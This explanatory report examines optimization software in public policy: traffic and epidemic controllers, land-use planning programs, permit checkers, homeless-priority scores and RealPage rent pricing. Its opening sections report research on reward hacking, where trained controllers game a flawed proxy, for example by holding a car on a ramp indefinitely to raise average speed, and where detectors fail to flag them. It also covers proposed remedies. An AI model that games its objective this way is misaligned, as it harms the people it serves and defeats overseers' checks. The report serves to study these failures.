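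Because the changes are sudden, a city could miss them when it tests software. Engineers might try a less capable controller, find that commutes improve, and then install a more capable one with the same objective. They would not have seen the blocked ramp in the earlier trial.

Automatic warnings did not work reliably either. Pan and colleagues built detectors that compared a new controller's actions with those of a trusted one in the same situations. In the average-speed case, three detectors gave a randomly chosen bad controller a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one 53, 55 and 71 percent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. One detector that did poorly there reached 89 percent on a bottleneck task, so a city would have to know in advance which detector suited its problem.

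### Who decides what the true goal is

The epidemic experiment simulated a population based on data from Austin, Texas. Restrictions on social contact had five levels, and each day the program could raise, lower or keep the current level. The proxy included health and the economy but not political consequences. Larger networks imposed restrictions sooner than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. They scored worse on the true goal because the public would have faced strict rules while few people were visibly ill, which might have caused unrest.

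Someone who thinks governments should act early in an epidemic could prefer the larger network's policy. That policy counts as a failure only if the goal should include political cost, at roughly the weight the researchers gave it.

The insulin task shows even more clearly that researchers choose which goal counts as the true one. Pan and colleagues took the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true goal, considering a patient who could not afford the safest plan. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same simulator but made health the true goal and cost the flawed proxy. A program that failed by one team's standard could have passed by the other's. The blocked ramp is a more convincing failure than either insulin case, since hardly anyone would defend leaving a driver there indefinitely.

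### How much the simulations resemble a city

The simulated drivers cannot take another route or call the highway department. On a real road, a ramp that stayed blocked for ten minutes would bring complaints whatever the average speed was. A ramp signal that held each car for an extra 40 seconds would be harder to notice and could run for years.

The networks were also tiny. The trusted controller in the average-speed case had a single layer of four units, and none of these programs had general knowledge of what roads are for. The trend toward worse results was observed only across these small networks and may not continue in systems that can recognize a stranded driver as a problem. Pan and colleagues also designed the proxies to be flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often a city's real objectives would fail.

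### Staying close to ordinary driving

When Laidlaw and colleagues simulated human-like driving, higher speeds correlated with shorter commutes, so a city that checked average speed against last year's traffic would probably have approved it as a proxy for commute time. The correlation broke down only after a program optimized for speed, because the program created situations that ordinary drivers almost never create.

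They based a definition of reward hacking on this observation. The definition starts from a baseline policy, an existing way of acting such as typical human driving. A proxy is acceptable if it correlates with the true goal under the baseline. Reward hacking occurs when a program that optimizes such a proxy does worse on the true goal than the baseline. The definition therefore excludes cases where the proxy didn't correlate with the true goal to begin with, and cases where the program falls short of the ideal but does no worse than the baseline.

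The remedy is to penalize the program for departing from the baseline. It maximizes

*P* − *λ*√*χ*², with *λ* = *σ*√(1 − *r*²)

where *P* is the average proxy reward, *σ* is the proxy's standard deviation under the baseline, and *r* is its correlation with the true goal there. The term *χ*² measures how much the program's mix of situations and actions differs from the baseline's. A better proxy needs a smaller penalty: *λ* is 0.95*σ* when *r* is 0.3, but 0.44*σ* when *r* is 0.9.

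The penalty is heaviest for situations that are rare under the baseline. If the only difference is that one situation takes up a share *p* of the time instead of *q*, then

√*χ*² = |*p* − *q*| / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

If a program makes a common situation occur 60 percent of the time instead of 50, the penalty is 0.2. If it makes a rare one occur 11 percent of the time instead of 1, the penalty is 1.0, five times as large. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so a program that blocks one receives a very large penalty.

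The table gives the median true scores in the merging task over five training runs. Scores closer to zero mean shorter commutes.

| Controller | True score (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Human-like baseline | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed with the penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true goal | −0.93 |

The program did about 25 times worse than ordinary driving without the penalty. Adding the penalty achieved 84 percent of the improvement that training on the true goal would have brought, even though the proxy reward was still wrong. The contrast is partly deliberate, because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings so that reward hacking would occur when no remedy was applied.

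The result also depended on *λ*, the strength of the penalty. At a quarter of the best *λ*, the true score was −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues found the best value by comparing true scores, which a city would not have. But *λ* never needs to exceed *σ*, because √(1 − *r*²) is at most 1, and an engineer can calculate *σ* from the proxy alone. With *λ* set to *σ*, five times the best value, the true score was −1.85, still better than ordinary driving.

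The remedy was much less useful in the epidemic task, where the baseline imitated a mix of hand-written and real government strategies. The best version of the penalty prevented reward hacking but achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that training on the true goal brought. A program that must stay close to current practice cannot find a much better policy that nobody has tried, and it would also preserve whatever is already unfair. If Boston had kept its school timetable close to the old one, families would have had less disruption, but most teenagers would still have started early.

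### Later attempts to improve the remedy

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained programs to perform well under the worst true goal that would still have a given correlation with the proxy. In the traffic and epidemic tasks, this gave better worst-case results than the 2024 method and comparable results on the actual goal. They also found that the 2024 traffic controller still entered some situations that never arose under the baseline. The network that estimated its distance from the baseline had received too little training, and longer training greatly reduced the problem.

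A second version of the method assumes engineers can list everything that might matter, such as commute time, acceleration and the gaps between cars, and are unsure only how much weight to give each. This lets engineers see which weights would make a controller look worst. But the method lost some of its advantage when the true goal included something missing from the list. The same kind of omission made many mid-century plans harmful.

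Another approach is to correct the proxy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ask a judge which is better, a run by the trained program or one by a reference policy. Their method then learns a correction to add to the proxy, mainly by lowering the reward for whatever the judge disliked, and the program trains again. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, because it serves only as a comparison. The method outperformed the baseline penalty overall, but in the traffic task its lead over the full set of rival methods was not statistically significant.

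To judge the runs, these tests used a formula that already contained the true goal. A human judge might do worse. For example, a highway driver who watched the two runs could prefer the one with the blocked ramp, so the choice of judges would matter as much as the choice of proxy.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that does not use a reference policy. Before learning from a surprising experience, the program forecasts how it would behave with and without learning from it, and rejects the experience if the resulting behavior would be worse by its current estimate of the reward. This prevented hacking in small grid worlds and simulated robots while performance kept improving. The program needs some early experience free of hacking to form a sound estimate, and the method has no traffic results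 yet.

### Writing the missing term

Engineers often just add what the proxy left out. Ibork, Won and Das (2026), in *Z-Merge*, designed a merging controller whose reward has six terms: traffic efficiency, safety, comfort, queue length, lane changes and a "deadlock" penalty for cars that stay in the acceleration lane. The deadlock term is

−exp(−*d*² / (10*L*))

where *d* is the car's distance from the end of the lane and *L* is the lane's length. In a 250-meter lane, a car at the very end receives −1, a car 50 meters back −0.37, and a car 100 meters back only −0.02. A car that stopped early would therefore almost escape this penalty, and the terms for its own speed and for the queue would have to discourage it. In simulation the controller merged more successfully than earlier methods. The engineers chose the six weights by experiment, so the reward still depends on their judgment of how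 much each term should count.

A city might instead ask a language model to write the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tried this with Google's Gemini 3 for highway driving, epidemic control and insulin dosing. Even with an extremely detailed description of the goal, Gemini often wrote a reward that matched the goal no better than one written without any description, though newer models may do better.

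The alternative worked better in all three tasks. Two copies of the model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss what might matter and agree on a short list of measurable features. A judge then chooses between imagined outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long lockdown or more cases under looser rules, and the method infers each feature's weight from those choices. This avoids trying out bad policies on real people. But if the discussion leaves out the wait on the ramp, the judge never compares it with anything, and its weight stays at zero.

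## Land-use plans and building permits: AI in zoning decisions

Zoning decisions last far longer than traffic signal timings. An American zoning code divides a city into districts and regulates how buildings in each may be used, how tall they may be and how far they must sit from the edge of the lot. The buildings may stand for a century, and owners buy land and borrow money expecting the rules to hold. England relies more on discretion. Its councils adopt local plans, then judge most applications individually against them.

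In experiments, researchers have trained programs to draw land-use plans for whole neighborhoods. Governments use much narrower tools to check building plans, digitize old records and summarize residents' comments.

### A neighborhood as a graph

In *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a program to choose sites for schools, clinics, offices, shops and parks. Because city blocks have irregular shapes, the program works on a graph in which each plot, stretch of road and junction is a point, and a line joins any two that touch. A triangular plot between three streets would become seven points, one for the plot, three for the streets and three for the junctions.

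To place a clinic, the program picks a line in its graph that joins a vacant plot to a junction. Fixed rules then cut a parcel from the plot at that junction and add points to the graph for the clinic and its boundaries. The researchers set the order of placement, starting with hospitals and schools, so the program chooses only where things go. Land left at the end becomes open space. A plan can still take 100 steps with about 4,000 choices at each, which is far too many combinations to try. Neural networks learned from more than a million trial plans which choices were promising.

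The program receives no reward for land use until the plan is complete. The reward is then

*R* = *αS* + *E*

where *S* is access to services, *E* is access to green space, and *α* is the weight on services. For each block of homes, the formula counts how many of five services (education, medical care, work, shopping and entertainment) lie within 500 meters in a straight line, and divides by five. *S* is the average over all the blocks. *E* is the share of residential land within 300 meters of a park or open space. In a separate stage the program can lay out roads, with a reward for dense, well-connected and suitably spaced streets.

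These goals come from the "15-minute city", the idea that everyday services should be within a 15-minute walk or bike ride. They favor putting shops and clinics among homes, whereas Brasília was planned with separate areas for different functions.

The researchers tested the program on an invented grid and on two real districts of Beijing, Huilongguan and Dahongmen, each about 4 square kilometers. In the real districts it kept the existing roads and planned only land use. Eight professional planners from Britain and China worked from the same maps and list of required facilities. The table shows the program's lead over them, using figures from the supplement to *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*.

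| | Lead over the best planner | Lead over the average planner |
|---|---|---|
| Huilongguan, services | None (a tie) | 11% |
| Huilongguan, green space | 18% | 57% |
| Dahongmen, services | 14% | 20% |
| Dahongmen, green space | 15% | 60% |

The program had trained on these two formulas a million times, so its high scores on them are not surprising. It is more surprising that a person using drafting software tied with it on services in Huilongguan.

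Zheng and colleagues also asked 100 designers with postgraduate training to choose between pairs of plans without knowing which came from the program. In Huilongguan, the program's plans won all five comparisons, with 57 to 85 votes out of 100. In Dahongmen, the votes split almost evenly. This is evidence that the plans looked sensible to professionals, but none of the voters would have to live in the places they were judging.

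The number of facilities, which the researchers set outside the program, mattered at least as much as how well the program placed them. When they required only two of each facility in Huilongguan, about 30 percent of residential blocks could reach a given service. When they required four, 55 percent could. That gain is much larger than the program's lead over the average planner, and it depends on how many schools and clinics someone is willing to pay for.

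### What the reward leaves out

*S* is an average over blocks of homes, so a block with 500 residents counts as much as one with 6,000. Suppose a district has one clinic to place and four blocks, three with 500 residents each and one with 6,000. The program would place the clinic near the three small blocks, which would raise *S* by 0.15 and serve 1,500 people, rather than near the large block, which would raise *S* by 0.05 and serve 6,000. The formula also gives full credit for a clinic 499 meters away and none for one 501 meters away, and it doesn't account for a railroad in between or whether the clinic has room for more patients.

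An engineer could correct those errors in an afternoon, but it would be harder to correct how the researchers handled existing land uses. They kept the homes and a few other sites, and treated the rest of each district as vacant. But Dahongmen has shops, warehouses and logistics businesses mixed in with its housing. The program could assign their land to a park without lowering its score, much as Washington's redevelopment agency could take Goldie Schneider's hardware store without finding anything wrong with the store.

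The reward has no term for rents. If a new park and school raised rents on a block and forced its tenants out, *S* and *E* would stay just as high, because both describe places rather than the people living in them. The reward also has no term for phasing, so a plan that closed a district's shops ten years before the new ones opened would score the same as one that replaced them one at a time.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that real planning must consider land ownership, public rights of way, segregation and gentrification. They also write that they left out hundreds of practical rules, such as not making a school site too narrow for a playground, and suggest that engineers can add such rules by blocking the actions that break them. This would work for the playground rule but not for gentrification, which no single placement causes and which depends on what landlords do afterward.

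They also present the program as an assistant. A planner would sketch the main centers and corridors, let the program fill in the details in less than a second, and then adjust the result. People needed 50 to 100 minutes for the same task. The planner can also change *α*. The researchers produced a service-oriented plan with *α* at 2 and a green plan with *α* at 0.5, also changing the number of facilities and parks. The service-oriented plan scored 0.71 on services and 0.60 on green space, while the green plan scored 0.43 and 0.89. Residents could compare the two plans, just as fire managers could use Kenneth Rider's adjustable formula to compare allocations.

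Later programs have kept the same basic form. *Intelli-Planner* (2026) adds a language model that recommends a use for each site, and its developers tested it on districts in Beijing, Chicago and Madrid. They gave every part of the reward the same weight, which is as much a judgment about what matters as any other weighting. *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers development around transit, and notes that most earlier work of this kind placed individual facilities or transport equipment.

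### Simulated residents

One response to a reward that leaves out residents' views is to simulate the residents. Zhou and Jin (2024), in *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning*, used the same two Beijing districts and created 1,000 residents for each with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. They used census figures to set each resident's age, sex, education and family size. They also added people whom planners often overlook, such as old people living alone and families with a sick member. Each simulated resident named the three to five kinds of facility they needed most.

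A more capable model, GPT-4 with vision, played the planner. Given a map, it proposed a use for each of 42 vacant sites. The residents then discussed the plan in four local groups, knowing only about sites within 500 meters of their homes. In each of three rounds, 50 of them spoke and the others received a summary. The planner then revised the part of the plan each group had discussed.

The table shows the results for Huilongguan, with every score on a scale from 0 to 1. "Satisfaction" is the share of a resident's stated needs that can be met within 500 meters of home, and "inclusion" is the same measure for the overlooked groups.

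| | Human planners | Reinforcement learning | Simulated discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 0.756 | 0.773 | 0.756 |
| Green space | 0.468 | 0.747 | 0.713 |
| Satisfaction | 0.650 | 0.708 | 0.787 |
| Inclusion | 0.475 | 0.716 | 0.773 |

The discussion helped somewhat. Satisfaction in Huilongguan rose from 0.738 after one round to 0.787 after three, and a fourth round brought no further gain. Across the two districts, satisfaction and inclusion fell by 4 to 6 percent when residents gave their opinions separately instead of talking to each other. In the printed excerpts, most residents liked the first plan, a few with special needs asked for changes, and others came to support them.

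But the comparison with human planners is close to circular. The simulated residents told the AI planner what they needed and wanted, then supplied the standard for judging its plan. The human planners worked without those conversations. The scores therefore measure how well a plan serves GPT-3.5's idea of a Beijing resident. Testing whether real residents want the same things would require surveying people in Huilongguan and comparing their answers with those of simulated people of the same age and family type. The comparison would also have to cover disagreements, because a model could get the average right and still greatly understate how much neighbors disagree.

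The simulated residents also had little to lose, because Zhou and Jin left out ownership and development costs. None of them could lose a shop or face a higher rent. In a companion paper, *Large language model empowered participatory urban planning*, Zhou, Lin and Li (2024) hope that low-cost simulated participants will strengthen participation. They could if a planner used them to think of questions before meeting the public, but they could weaken it if a city short of money used the simulation in place of public consultation.

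### Checking plans after the Los Angeles fires

In January 2025, wildfires destroyed thousands of homes in Altadena, an unincorporated part of Los Angeles County, and in Pacific Palisades, a neighborhood of the city of Los Angeles. The county and the city both adopted software from the Australian company Archistar to check building plans before an official sees them. Cal OES's *Governor Newsom announces launch of new AI tool* quotes the chair of the county board, who hoped the software would help homeowners submit plans that met the code from the start.

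An owner uploads drawings as a PDF. The software finds the relevant measurements and compares them with the rules clause by clause. For example, a house rebuilt "like for like" may exceed the old one's height and footprint by no more than 10 percent. Green marks compliance, red marks a needed correction, and yellow or blue marks something a person must review (Pasadena Now, *Altadena Rebuild Sees Surge in Permits, But Review Bottlenecks Persist*, 2025). The owner can revise the drawings and try again, then attach the software's report to the permit application. The county fully launched the tool on October 1, 2025. In the city, owners could apply without using it (Los Angeles Mayor's Office, *City launches beta testing*).

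LA County's *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026) lists smoke alarms, room sizes, windows and stairs among the things the software can check. The same slides list structural plans, energy documents, and mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans as things it can't check. The software's results are only informational, so county planners still review the plans, and a public works engineer must handle everything the software can't read.

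Archistar promised much more in its part of that presentation, describing permit times falling from 12 months to one or two months, or to zero in cities that allow fully automatic approval. LA County is more modest on its own page, where it says the automated report alone may take up to 10 business days, though it can arrive sooner.

Permit records show no such fall. In *Altadenans are rushing to rebuild, but progress is slow*, a 2026 analysis for the *Los Angeles Times*, Smith found that the median time from application to permit in Altadena rose from 127 days in December to 155 days the following spring. The earliest permits went to the quickest applicants, so the median was likely to rise as slower cases finished, and the increase doesn't show that the software slowed permitting. A fair test would compare similar owners who did and did not use the software.

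Smith's figures show why a zoning checker could have only a limited effect. He followed 238 applications filed in September 2025. By the end of March, 81 had permits. Only three had not cleared zoning review, while 84 were waiting for approval of their building plans and 25 lacked complete plans. The county reported that cases spent an average of 32 days in its review and 122 days waiting for the applicant. If every county review had been instant, the average case would have been only about a fifth shorter. In the city, a land-use attorney told Crosstown that the main obstacle was getting approvals from more than a dozen departments (*Palisades post-fire rebuilding efforts start to sputter*, 2026).

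The software could save more time by sparing applicants a redesign. Rupert Garcia, an Altadena owner whose house had burned down, lost the like-for-like exemption because he added 250 square feet to the rebuilt house. The county then wanted his front door moved because it faced the wrong side of a corner lot, and the redesign took four months. An automatic check on the first day might have warned him that he would lose the exemption if he added the space. It would not have assessed whether the position of the door justified a four-month delay for his family.

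Seattle has better evidence on accuracy. It tested a similar product, CivCheck, on past applications that its own staff had reviewed. City of Seattle (2026) reports that the software was right 87 percent of the time about whether an application was complete and 92 percent of the time about whether a design complied. If a set of plans needs 25 compliance checks, 92 percent accuracy means about two wrong answers. The type of error matters because a false alarm wastes an architect's time, while a missed violation may end up in the building.

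According to Stateline's *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*, Seattle's pilot of CivCheck's tool showed about 50 percent fewer days for intake and 35 percent fewer rounds of corrections. Both figures are estimates from modeling what the tool would have done. CivCheck's employees entered the applications, as City of Seattle explains, so the test did not show how ordinary applicants would manage. The city concluded that it was not ready to adopt the tool fully.

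### Records and comments in England

English councils hold about 200,000 paper or scanned records that restrict what property owners may do. Some protect trees, some protect historic areas, and some withdraw the usual right to make small changes without permission. A planning officer who misses one may approve something the council had forbidden. A government tool called Extract reads a scanned document, finds the map in it, matches that map to a modern one, and traces the protected trees or boundaries. It became available to every council in England in June 2026.

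The government's own *Extract evaluation* tested Extract on 413 documents that people had already digitized. Extract produced a draft in about two minutes, while completing a whole record by hand took 15 minutes to 2 hours. About two-thirds of drafts were expected to need only minor edits. The evaluation estimated that Extract would save 40 to 55 percent of officers' time after allowing for corrections, but concluded that it was not suitable as an automated solution. Extract performed worst on old maps and rural land, because it depends on street names and landmarks to work out where a map belongs.

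For an area, a "good" draft had to meet this standard:

land inside both boundaries / land inside either boundary ≥ 0.8

Suppose the true area is a square 100 meters wide and the draft places it 10 meters too far east. The two squares overlap by 90 meters and together span 110, so the score is 90/110, or 0.82, and the draft passes. Ten meters can be the width of a house lot. The same tolerance applied to individual trees, so a draft could put a protected oak in the neighbor's yard. These standards are reasonable for a draft, and the housing ministry's *Extract unlocking England's planning data* (2026) says officers confirm the data before anyone uses it. But an officer who has seen twenty good drafts may stop checking new ones against the original.

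A second tool, closer to the decision itself, sorts and summarizes householder applications, such as loft conversions and extensions, and drafts an initial assessment of each. Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils began testing it in 2026. The government's press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, gives a target of cutting the average case from eight weeks to four. A qualified officer must approve every assessment. Householder applications make up nearly 70 percent of planning applications, so if the tool goes national in 2027 as planned, its draft would be the starting point for most planning decisions in England.

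PlanAI, which Greater Cambridge's planning service developed with the University of Liverpool, summarizes public responses to local plan consultations. The first trial cut the analysis from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. MHCLG's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) reports that the ministry then provided £45,000 to test the tool with five more authorities. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports efficiency gains of around 90 percent in those tests, but adds that removing personal details, formatting the data and rerunning the tool took some authorities two to three weeks.

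In Greenwich, London, the AI attached some comments to the wrong policies, especially where policies overlapped. Some early reports on themes also failed to distinguish issues that many people had raised from issues that few had. In Greater Cambridge, about 5 percent of respondents opted out of AI analysis, and officers read their comments in the usual way.

The ministry describes PlanAI's output as an impartial account that does not weigh people's views, but any summary leaves things out. Suppose 200 people object to a building's height and one mentions that the lane beside it floods every winter. The comment about flooding may be more useful, and it is easier to lose. Officers can guard against this by reading the comments that fit no theme, though doing so uses up some of the time saved.

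### Speed, discretion and who objects

Slow and unpredictable permission makes housing more expensive, because builders pay interest on land while they wait and may avoid projects that could be refused. Consistent checking reduces that risk and gives a first-time applicant the same answer as a developer with a good lawyer. These are strong arguments for automating the parts of a permit that involve only measurement. They are weaker evidence that a city will get more housing, because software that instantly enforces a limit of one house per lot still allows only one house, and the city would have to change the limit to get more.

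Discretion lets officials depart from a rule that suits most sites but not the one under review. An official quoted by Stateline said that AI doesn't necessarily catch a proposal that meets the requirements on paper but has unusual site conditions or effects on its neighborhood, while a planner knows the context. Neighbors' objections can supply the same kind of local knowledge, but they can also keep new residents out, because the future tenants of an apartment building seldom attend the meeting about it.

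The people who attend planning and zoning meetings are not typical residents. In *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), the political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick matched speakers named in the minutes of such meetings in Massachusetts to voter records. Speakers were more likely to be older, male, longtime residents and homeowners, and they opposed new housing much more often than the general public did.

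This is a good reason not to treat a meeting as a vote, but a weaker reason to ignore what the speakers say, because someone who has lived on a street for 30 years is the person most likely to know that it floods. Officials can check a claim about flooding and act on it even if only one person makes it, and they can give much less weight to the number of people who dislike apartments. A summary that ranks themes by how many comments each received would encourage officials to put the dislike of apartments ahead of the flooding.

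Automatic permits also require residents to share local knowledge earlier, while the council is writing its plan, because software and officers then apply fixed rules to each application. Few residents comment at that stage. Greenwich, a borough of about 290,000 people, received 3,000 comments on its plan from 600 respondents. Even if all of them lived there, that is about 0.2 percent of the population.

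## Housing: a priority score for homeless people and a program that sets rents

Zoning rules limit how many homes a city can have. Other programs affect who gets the existing homes and what they pay. Many American communities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to decide which homeless people to house first, and many large landlords set rents with software from RealPage, a Texas company.

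### Scoring vulnerability

Far more people need housing help than local agencies can serve. To receive federal money, the agencies must use an assessment tool that gives priority to the most vulnerable people. The most common tool has been the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT, according to Cheng, Drayton and colleagues' *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024). The VI-SPDAT combines earlier tools from the consulting firm OrgCode and the nonprofit Community Solutions.

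*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) describes the version Los Angeles used, which had 34 mostly yes-or-no questions about a person's history of homelessness, risks, daily functioning and health. The answers produced a score from 0 to 17, and staff directed people with higher scores to housing with more support. Los Angeles also used to rank people in a queue by score, according to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025).

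Such a queue can put the wrong person first. In a simplified, invented example, each "yes" adds one point. Ruth has lived outside for six years and hears voices. She has never met the interviewer and fears that honest answers will bring the police, so she denies most of her problems. Daniel has been homeless for eight months and has asthma and depression. He knows the interviewer and answers fully.

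| Area | Ruth, if she answered fully | Ruth, as recorded | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of homelessness | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Risks | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Daily functioning | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Health | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **12** | **5** | **8** |

Daniel gets the next home, although Ruth needs it more. Full answers would fix this error but not every error, because a yes-or-no question about chronic illness can't distinguish a mild condition from one likely to kill someone.

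### What the scores measured

Cheng and colleagues cite interviews in which policymakers and caseworkers had mixed feelings about the tool's accuracy. What clients disclosed depended on how much they trusted the caseworker, and scores also varied with clients' moods and how well staff prompted them, so two interviewers could give the same person different scores. Cheng and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Brown and others as evidence that the tool was poorly validated. *Scoping review of the characteristics assessed by vulnerability indices* reports that this study examined a version with 50 questions and a maximum score of 20, so the study's results may not apply exactly to the Los Angeles version.

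In a 2018 analysis, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, compared its clients' VI-SPDAT scores with what happened to them. It found that the VI-SPDAT was not effective at identifying the people at greatest risk of harm, and that scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. Returns are an imperfect test, because people with high scores were more likely to get help, which should have made them less likely to return.

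In August 2020 the county replaced the interview with the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), a machine-learning program that uses records from the county's jail, courts, health services and shelters. It predicts whether, within 12 months, a person will go to jail, enter a hospital for a mental health or addiction problem, or visit an emergency room at least four times. It combines the three predictions into a score from 1 to 10.

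These outcomes are proxies too. The hospital data show no bad outcome for someone who avoids hospitals or dies outside before reaching one. The new tool also ranked people very differently from the old one. When Cheng and colleagues calculated AHA scores for people who had taken the VI-SPDAT, the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.22, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

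The table compares single adults before and after the change.

| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score before (1 to 16) | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Average AHA score after (1 to 10) | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Enrolled in a housing program before | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Enrolled in a housing program after | 19.5% | 23.3% |

Black and white clients with the same VI-SPDAT score were equally likely to enroll. White clients enrolled more often overall, at least partly because they received higher scores. They also had somewhat higher rates of disability and long-term homelessness, so some of the difference in scores may have been accurate.

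The new scores removed that difference, but the gap in enrollment remained. A likely reason is a fallback survey, made from VI-SPDAT questions, for people with too few county records. If it gives a higher score than the AHA, the higher score counts. White clients were about twice as likely to take the survey, and 30.0 percent of the White clients who took it enrolled, compared with 15.4 percent of Black clients. Without the people who took the survey, the enrollment rates are roughly 21 percent for White clients and 20 percent for Black clients.

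This explanation is tentative because the county gave the survey only 399 times, and white clients more often met other conditions for help. The pandemic also changed housing policy in the same period. Enrollment doesn't mean that a person moved into a home, so the study can't show whether the new tool prevented deaths or kept more people housed.

### After the VI-SPDAT

By December 2020 the tool's maintainers had announced that they would phase it out, partly because of criticism that it was poorly validated and racially biased. Some communities kept using it. Santa Clara County (2022), in California, was still issuing instructions for its own version in October 2022.

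Los Angeles now uses a revised questionnaire, and the score helps determine whether someone is eligible instead of setting their place in a queue. Small errors now matter less for anyone well above the cutoff. If the cutoff were 4, both Ruth and Daniel would qualify, but if only one home were available, someone would still have to choose between them.

Leaving that choice to caseworkers has its own risks. They may favor clients they know, or those who are persistent or easy to work with, and outsiders can't check reasons that nobody wrote down. In Allegheny, staff at least applied the VI-SPDAT evenly, and researchers could find the racial difference in scores because everyone had one. The gap after 2020 was largest among people who took the fallback survey, which staff sometimes used when the rules didn't require it. Discretion may have contributed to that gap, although missing records explain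 much of the survey's use. In a better test, caseworkers would rank people without seeing their scores, and researchers would compare the caseworkers' ranking and the ranking by score with what happened to those people.

### How RealPage recommends a rent

RealPage's customers want something much easier to measure than vulnerability. A landlord knows exactly how much rent came in last month.

The company sells three programs: AI Revenue Management, YieldStar and Lease Rent Options (LRO). Before a settlement in November 2025, the first two used confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). LRO relied on data that landlords entered themselves. In AI Revenue Management, one model predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply for an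 apartment, and two others predict whether current tenants will renew. The software uses these predictions to estimate supply and demand at the building.

RealPage's full formula is not public, but the landlord's basic problem is to maximize

profit = (*p* − *c*) × *q*

where *p* is the rent, *q* is the number of apartments the landlord can fill at that rent, and *c* is the cost of renting one out. The cost includes the chance of getting a higher rent by waiting. The landlord may earn more with a few apartments empty than with a full building at a lower rent. A family that can't afford the increase and moves out matters only as a vacancy, much as urban renewal agencies' accounts left out what displaced tenants lost.

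Landlords could override the software's recommended rent or let the software apply it automatically within set limits. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) alleges that RealPage used several strategies to get property managers to accept its prices automatically.

The federal government also objected to guardrails, rules that could override the models. It alleged that the software would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' rents, but could recommend one above the matching ceiling. Suppose the floor is $1,400 and the ceiling is $1,700. If the models favor $1,340 for one apartment and $1,760 for another, the guardrails raise the first to $1,400 and leave the second unchanged. The average recommendation rises from $1,550 to $1,580, even if the models erred equally in both directions.

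### Why a shared optimizer can raise rents

Competition normally limits rents because tenants can move to another building, but they have fewer places to go if every building raises its rent at once. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) uses estimates that a typical building loses about 4.79 percent of its demand if it alone raises its rent by 1 percent. If the whole market raises rents by 1 percent, demand falls by only 1.93 percent.

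Suppose a building has 100 tenants who each pay $1,500 a month, and renting out an apartment costs the landlord $1,187 a month. At that cost, $1,500 is roughly the most profitable rent for a landlord acting alone. The table shows what happens if the rent goes up by $30, or 2 percent.

| | Tenants | Profit per apartment | Total monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No increase | 100 | $313 | $31,300 |
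| Only this building raises its rent | 90.4 | $343 | About $31,000 |
| Every building raises its rent | 96.1 | $343 | About $33,000 |

A landlord acting alone would keep the rent at $1,500. A program that maximized the landlords' combined profit would raise it, without the landlords having to speak to each other. The example assumes that the program pursues their combined profit, which is much harder to establish than the fact that they all use the same program.

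The effect also depends on how many nearby landlords use the same program. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates that RealPage software helped price nearly one in four apartments in multifamily buildings. North Carolina alleged a higher local share, about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV.

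### Estimates of the effect on rents

The most detailed evidence comes from Calder-Wang and Kim's *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2026). They used press releases, industry surveys and social media profiles to work out which management companies had adopted pricing software, then matched those companies to data on rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019.

They first compared adopters with similar buildings in the same area that didn't use the software. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, adopters charged lower rents and had fewer vacancies. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. The lower rents in the recession are good evidence that the software helps landlords respond to the market, as its defenders say. The higher rents in the recovery could come from either this responsiveness or coordination among landlords.

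To separate the two, Calder-Wang and Kim looked at neighborhoods where more landlords used the same program. If the software only made landlords more responsive, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more of them adopted it. Instead, rents were higher and occupancy was lower. Rising costs could produce the same pattern, so the researchers also modeled renters' choices in ten cities and tested whether landlords using the software priced as if to maximize their own profits or their joint profit. The joint-profit model fit the data better among users of the same program, but not across users of different programs.

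The estimated effect of this coordination was $25 a month per apartment in 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month for the paper's 4.2 million apartments comes to $1.26 billion. They had no access to the software, so they can't explain how the coordination arose, and they take no position on whether it was illegal.

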